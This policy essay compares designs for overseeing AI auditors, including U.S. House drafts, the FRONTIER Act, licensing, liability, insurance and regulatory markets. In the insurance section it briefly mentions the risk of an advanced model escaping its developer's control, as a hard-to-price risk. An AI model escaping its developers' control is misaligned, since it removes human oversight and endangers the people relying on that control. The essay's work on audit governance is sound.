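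The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests giving model evaluations to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. RAND, which has long experience of classified research, might work with the Center for Democracy and Technology, which knows more about civil rights. Neither relies on income from certifying AI developers, so both would have less reason to be lenient. Somebody would still need the power to replace an institution that tested badly.

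### Who could remove an auditor under the federal proposals?

The most detailed plan in Congress is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft dated 2 June. Its named sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) calculations. Each would have to hire a licensed auditor, which the draft also calls an IVO, and be audited every six months.

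The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would decide who gets a licence and who loses it. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. The director could grant a licence only after finding the plan adequate for every type of catastrophic risk in the draft. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage.

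The director could also order a back-check, an extra audit to reproduce an earlier auditor's findings. The earlier auditor could not know in advance which findings would be rechecked. However, developers would still choose their auditors.

The rules for removing an auditor are severe. The director would have to revoke an auditor's licence if it departed seriously from its plan or lost its independence, which is reasonable. But the director would also have to revoke the licence if catastrophic risks from models the auditor had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, or if new technology made the auditor's methods obsolete. A careful auditor could therefore lose its licence because a developer deceived it, or because nobody had yet worked out how to find the fault.

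The draft's grounds for revocation could discourage honesty. The draft requires an auditor to tell the director within seven days of discovering that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, but that report might be used as evidence for removing the auditor. It would be better to make revocation depend on carelessness or dishonesty, and to require an auditor with outdated methods to update them first.

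The draft is less clear about punishments short of removal. It forbids auditors from knowingly making misrepresentations and refers to the director's authority to suspend or "otherwise discipline" them. But the fines in its audit section, of up to $1 million a day, apply to developers. The section would also expire three years after becoming law unless Congress renewed it. Since the draft allows a year before the first audit, developers might be audited only four or five times.

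In July the same sponsors offered a narrower bill, drawn from the June draft according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would require large developers to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce and undergo an independent audit every year. According to the sponsors' summary, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would have to publish a redacted version of the audit report. The June draft, by contrast, would have exempted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests.

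PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary on a legislation-tracking site, describes the auditors as "licensed independent verifiers". *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the Under Secretary takes over most of the role that the June draft gave to the centre's director. If the Under Secretary also takes over licensing, one official could again decide which auditors may work. The Commerce Secretary would appoint that official without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms every other Under Secretary in the department.

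A single official can act faster than a five-member board like the PCAOB's. But a Commerce Secretary who wanted to protect or punish a developer would have only one person to persuade or replace. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the Secretary could also suspend a dangerous model in an emergency. Auditors licensed by the Secretary's appointee might hesitate to contradict the Secretary about whether a model was dangerous. A fixed term for the Under Secretary and a right of appeal for auditors would reduce both risks.

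CBS News reports that OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). That support means more than its backing for California's laws, which don't require audits. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) welcomes the bill but wants truly independent verification and wants companies to record each decision when they make it. Inspectors who oversee the auditors would need those records too.

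The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on 23 July and lists no later action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If the bill has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

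Anthropic has circulated a looser proposal, a confidential draft that Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said that a passage overriding some state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

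The leaked terms are hard to reconcile with the essay Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published four months earlier. He wanted the government to authorise and inspect any private organisation that tested models. Dropping this authorisation requirement would let new evaluators start work sooner, which is useful while there are so few. But with no authorisation to revoke, the government would need some other way to stop a dishonest evaluator from going to work for another developer.

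Federal rules could also affect what the states do. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want national standards, including for audits, instead of differing state ones. A national licence for auditors of the largest developers might leave California's IVOs with little work. But all three federal proposals concentrate on the most advanced AI, so none offers much protection to people rejected by a badly audited hiring tool.

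### The case against a dedicated body

An oversight body makes it more expensive to become an auditor, and licensing probably raises the cost most. Raji and colleagues cite substantial evidence that licensing an occupation reduces the supply of its services, and much weaker evidence that it improves quality. Several studies found that changing the licensing rules for accountants did not meaningfully affect their quality. Stricter licensing of dentists did not improve their patients' teeth on average. Many small auditors also left the market after Congress created the PCAOB.

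For this reason, Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional organisation, with an oversight board above it. Accreditation would keep fewer people out of auditing, but lenient auditors could work without it.

The risk of a shortage of auditors depends on the kind of audit. Suppose eight large developers each need two audits a year, and each audit takes a team three months. Four teams could do all 16, although conflicts of interest would justify having several more. Licensing ten teams for this work seems manageable. Hiring tools are much more widespread, so requiring a demanding licence for everyone who calculates an impact ratio could create the kind of queue that followed Europe's new rules on medical devices. Registration and random checks of completed audits would suit that work better.

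Existing auditors may also write the entry rules to suit themselves. Audit firms that have called for rules, including Schellman and A-LIGN, would gain from them, since compulsory audits bring in clients and compulsory qualifications keep out rivals. Their arguments can still be right. A good test of such firms is whether they also support rules that work against their own interests, such as surprise checks of their past audits, published inspection results, and limits on how long they can keep a client.

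Well-designed qualifications can keep the profession open to specialists who have never worked for an audit firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic certificate in AI, audit methods and ethics, with optional endorsements in fields such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without the certificate could still join an audit in a limited role, such as carrying out technical analysis. Graduate students and other academics could train as auditors and earn extra money from part-time work.

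The June draft's demand for independence from the AI industry could also restrict entry to the profession, if regulators used it to exclude everyone who had worked for a developer. Requiring people to wait before auditing a former employer would exclude fewer of them.

Critics who work without a client could suffer most from a badly written licensing law. Many already face legal threats. Raji and colleagues report that Instagram threatened researchers at the German group AlgorithmWatch, and that the face-recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed campaigners who had investigated it. A law that let only licensed people examine AI systems would give such companies another way to threaten their critics.

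Legislators can avoid this by requiring a licence only to sign the reports that a law requires, and leaving everyone free to test and criticise. A newspaper could then investigate a chatbot without asking permission, but a developer could not use the article as its yearly audit. Raji and colleagues would go further and let journalists, public-interest groups and law firms become certified, because academics may favour new questions over those that matter most to the people affected.

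An oversight body might also protect unpaid critics. Brundage and colleagues want a legal "safe harbor" to shield people who test systems in good faith from being sued or losing their accounts, provided they disclose faults responsibly and don't misuse what they find. At present a company can treat almost any unwelcome test as a breach of its terms of service. If an oversight body published rules on good practice, courts would find it easier to recognise responsible research.

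A new body would also overlap with regulators that already know their industries. The FDA reviews medical devices that contain AI, for example, and the National Transportation Safety Board has investigated crashes of self-driving cars. These agencies can judge better than a general AI body what an audit in their field should test. Manheim and colleagues note that software designing dental implants should face stricter checks than software designing car parts, which needs more care than software making objects for games.

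Oversight can be divided between a central body and industry regulators. The central body could check that auditors are independent, keep proper records and report honestly, since these duties hardly change from one industry to another. Industry regulators, such as the FDA or a transport regulator, would set the tests. An audit firm would register once, and a ban would apply in every industry. The law would have to specify which regulator leads an investigation. California's exception for accountants is already unclear on this point.

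The most troubling objection is that official oversight could make people trust audits more than they should. Companies already exaggerate what tests have shown. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI boasted that its product was perfectly accurate for every demographic group, citing a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not settle the legal and ethical complaints about how the company had collected people's photographs. An auditor's official registration number or licence would make such advertising more convincing.

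Restaurant hygiene grades are a cautionary example. One analysis of ten American jurisdictions, also cited by Raji and colleagues, found that grades were inflated and inconsistent. Grading also took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards. Diners who saw the letter on the door could not tell how unreliable it might be.

An oversight body can limit this problem by controlling what companies say about their audits. Each public summary could state what the auditor examined, how much access it had and when the conclusion expires. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse automatically once an important assumption behind them stops being true, for instance after a major change to the model. They also propose a public website listing each developer's auditor and latest results.

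None of this helps if the audits are poor and nobody checks them. The objection therefore applies most strongly to a register without inspections, such as California's. If a government cannot afford to inspect auditors, it may do less harm by giving them no official status.

### Could liability, insurance or competing regulators do the job?

Holding careless auditors liable for the harm they help to cause would not require a new agency. Courts rarely do this now when the loss is financial, but a legislature could change the law. Liability would also encourage auditors to use good judgement, whereas an inspector might reward them for keeping tidy records.

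However, an advanced AI system could do harm that far exceeds an auditor's fee. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 for an audit and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carelessly missing a fault that then causes $1 billion of damage. The expected liability is $1 million, twice the fee. A large accounting firm that could pay such a claim would turn the work down or charge far more for it. A specialist firm worth $20 million could lose only $20 million, so its expected loss is $20,000. It would take the job with little extra reason to be careful, and the victims would recover at most 2% of their losses.

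Liability could thus drive away auditors who can afford to compensate people while barely affecting those who cannot. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny is most valuable. They favor protecting auditors who follow good practice, while ensuring that either the developer or the auditor remains responsible for the harm.

The June draft of the Great American AI Act goes much further in protecting auditors. If a catastrophic risk in a model came to pass, nobody could sue a licensed auditor of that model except over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand the auditor's documents until the auditor had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. An auditor who had complied with the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

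Such broad immunity would make the director's supervision almost the only protection against a careless auditor of these models. If the director inspected files and ordered back-checks, this might work better than lawsuits that take a decade, as those against TÜV Rheinland did. If the director did neither, an auditor could be grossly careless and face no consequences. It would be safer to cap what a merely careless auditor owes and require auditors to carry insurance up to that amount. Victims would get some compensation, and insurers would have a reason to find out which auditors were careless.

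Insurers could also influence developers. A company that insures a developer loses money if an audit misses a serious fault, so unlike the developer, it doesn't want a lenient report. It could refuse cover unless it trusted the auditor, or charge less after a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues expect this to work better for the ordinary risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. An insurer can use past claims to estimate how often a customer service chatbot gives costly wrong advice, but it has no past claims to help it estimate the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

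If a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount from a $100 million accident as from a $10 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for audits aimed at preventing the larger accident.

Many companies do not know whether their ordinary insurance policies cover harm from AI. Some insurers want to exclude it, which often requires a regulator's approval, while others have begun to sell special cover. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to rule quickly on requests for exclusions and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. Their advice is sensible, although two of the paper's many contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit from more demand for such insurance. Other contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models.

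As customers, governments could put similar pressure on developers. A health ministry could buy AI only from companies that an accredited auditor had thoroughly audited. It could start without waiting for a new regulator, but its conditions would not apply to developers that sell nothing to the government. It would also need a trustworthy way to tell which auditors deserved accreditation.

The boldest alternative is a regulatory market, which Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Each AI company must hire one of them but can choose which. The regulators write the detailed rules, check that their clients follow them, and compete to do this cheaply and well.

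Competition among private regulators could produce better methods than a government would devise, because a regulator that found a faster way to test for dangerous behaviour could win clients with it. The June draft includes part of this idea, letting each auditor propose its own methods for the director to approve. The first AI version of California's SB 813 also resembled the idea.

But a private regulator can also win clients by being lenient. Raji and colleagues cite studies of vehicle inspections, which found that drivers were less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had failed their car, and that they favoured lenient inspectors when they had a choice. PIP chose the certifier for its own breast implants, which carried the same risk.

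Supporters can reply that the government would take away the licence of any private regulator whose clients caused too much harm. For common harms, such as wrong answers about benefits, officials could count the errors and compare regulators fairly quickly. Rare disasters give much less information. Suppose a good regulator's clients together have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a bad regulator's clients have a 5% chance. After three years, the good regulator has a 97% chance of a clean record and the bad one has an 86% chance.

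Many people might be hurt before accidents revealed which private regulator was bad. To identify the bad regulator sooner, officials would have to read its files, repeat some of its tests and be ready to remove it. The government would then be running an oversight body for private regulators instead of auditors.
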